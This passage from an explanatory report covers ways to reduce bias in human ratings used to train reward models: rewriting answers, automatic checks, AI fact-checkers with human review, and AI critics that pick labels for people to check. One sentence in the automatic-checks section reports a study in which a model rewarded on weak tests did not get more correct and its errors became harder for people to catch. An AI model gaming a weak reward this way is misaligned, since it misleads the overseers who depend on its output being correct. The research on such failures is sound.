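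Rewriting answers takes little effort, but someone has to check that the claims haven't changed, as in an audit. Rewriting could also remove hedges that were useful warnings, or a layout that helped raters check a calculation. Votes on the rewritten answers wouldn't measure which style users prefer, so the developer would have to collect those preferences separately. For training, the developer could attach each vote to the original answers. The reward model would then be trained on polished and plain answers with labels that didn't depend on their polish, which addresses the bias earlier than the corrections to reward models described above.

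### Automatic checks and what remains for raters

A program can run code, recalculate a sum or search a document for a quotation, and an answer's confident tone doesn't affect the result. Once the test exists, each check takes very little effort. But the test must cover the errors that matter. When Wen and colleagues rewarded an AI model for writing programs, judged by only the two simplest tests, the programs did not become more correct, and people missed more of their errors.

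For claims that no program can settle, an AI fact-checker can handle the clearer cases. Jain's was right on 87.7% of sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers replaced its verdicts on the 280 most difficult sentences, 15% of the total, with the majority view of human raters. It reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the search results and quotations. These gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "difficult" using the same sentences, and some of the raters who saw quotations had already practised.

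An AI can also choose which labels people review. On a set of about 50,000 images in *ACT as Human* (2025), the best AI critic sent people 2,692 labels that were already correct, compared with 4,866 under random selection.

Raters would still have to judge whether a source is trustworthy, whether a true statement misleads, and which of two correct answers is more useful. They may also need to look for what is missing. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no AI system caught were omissions, though the test doesn't show that people would have found them. Developers also need carefully checked human labels to measure how often an automatic fact-checker is wrong. Jain and colleagues used three specially trained raters for each sentence.
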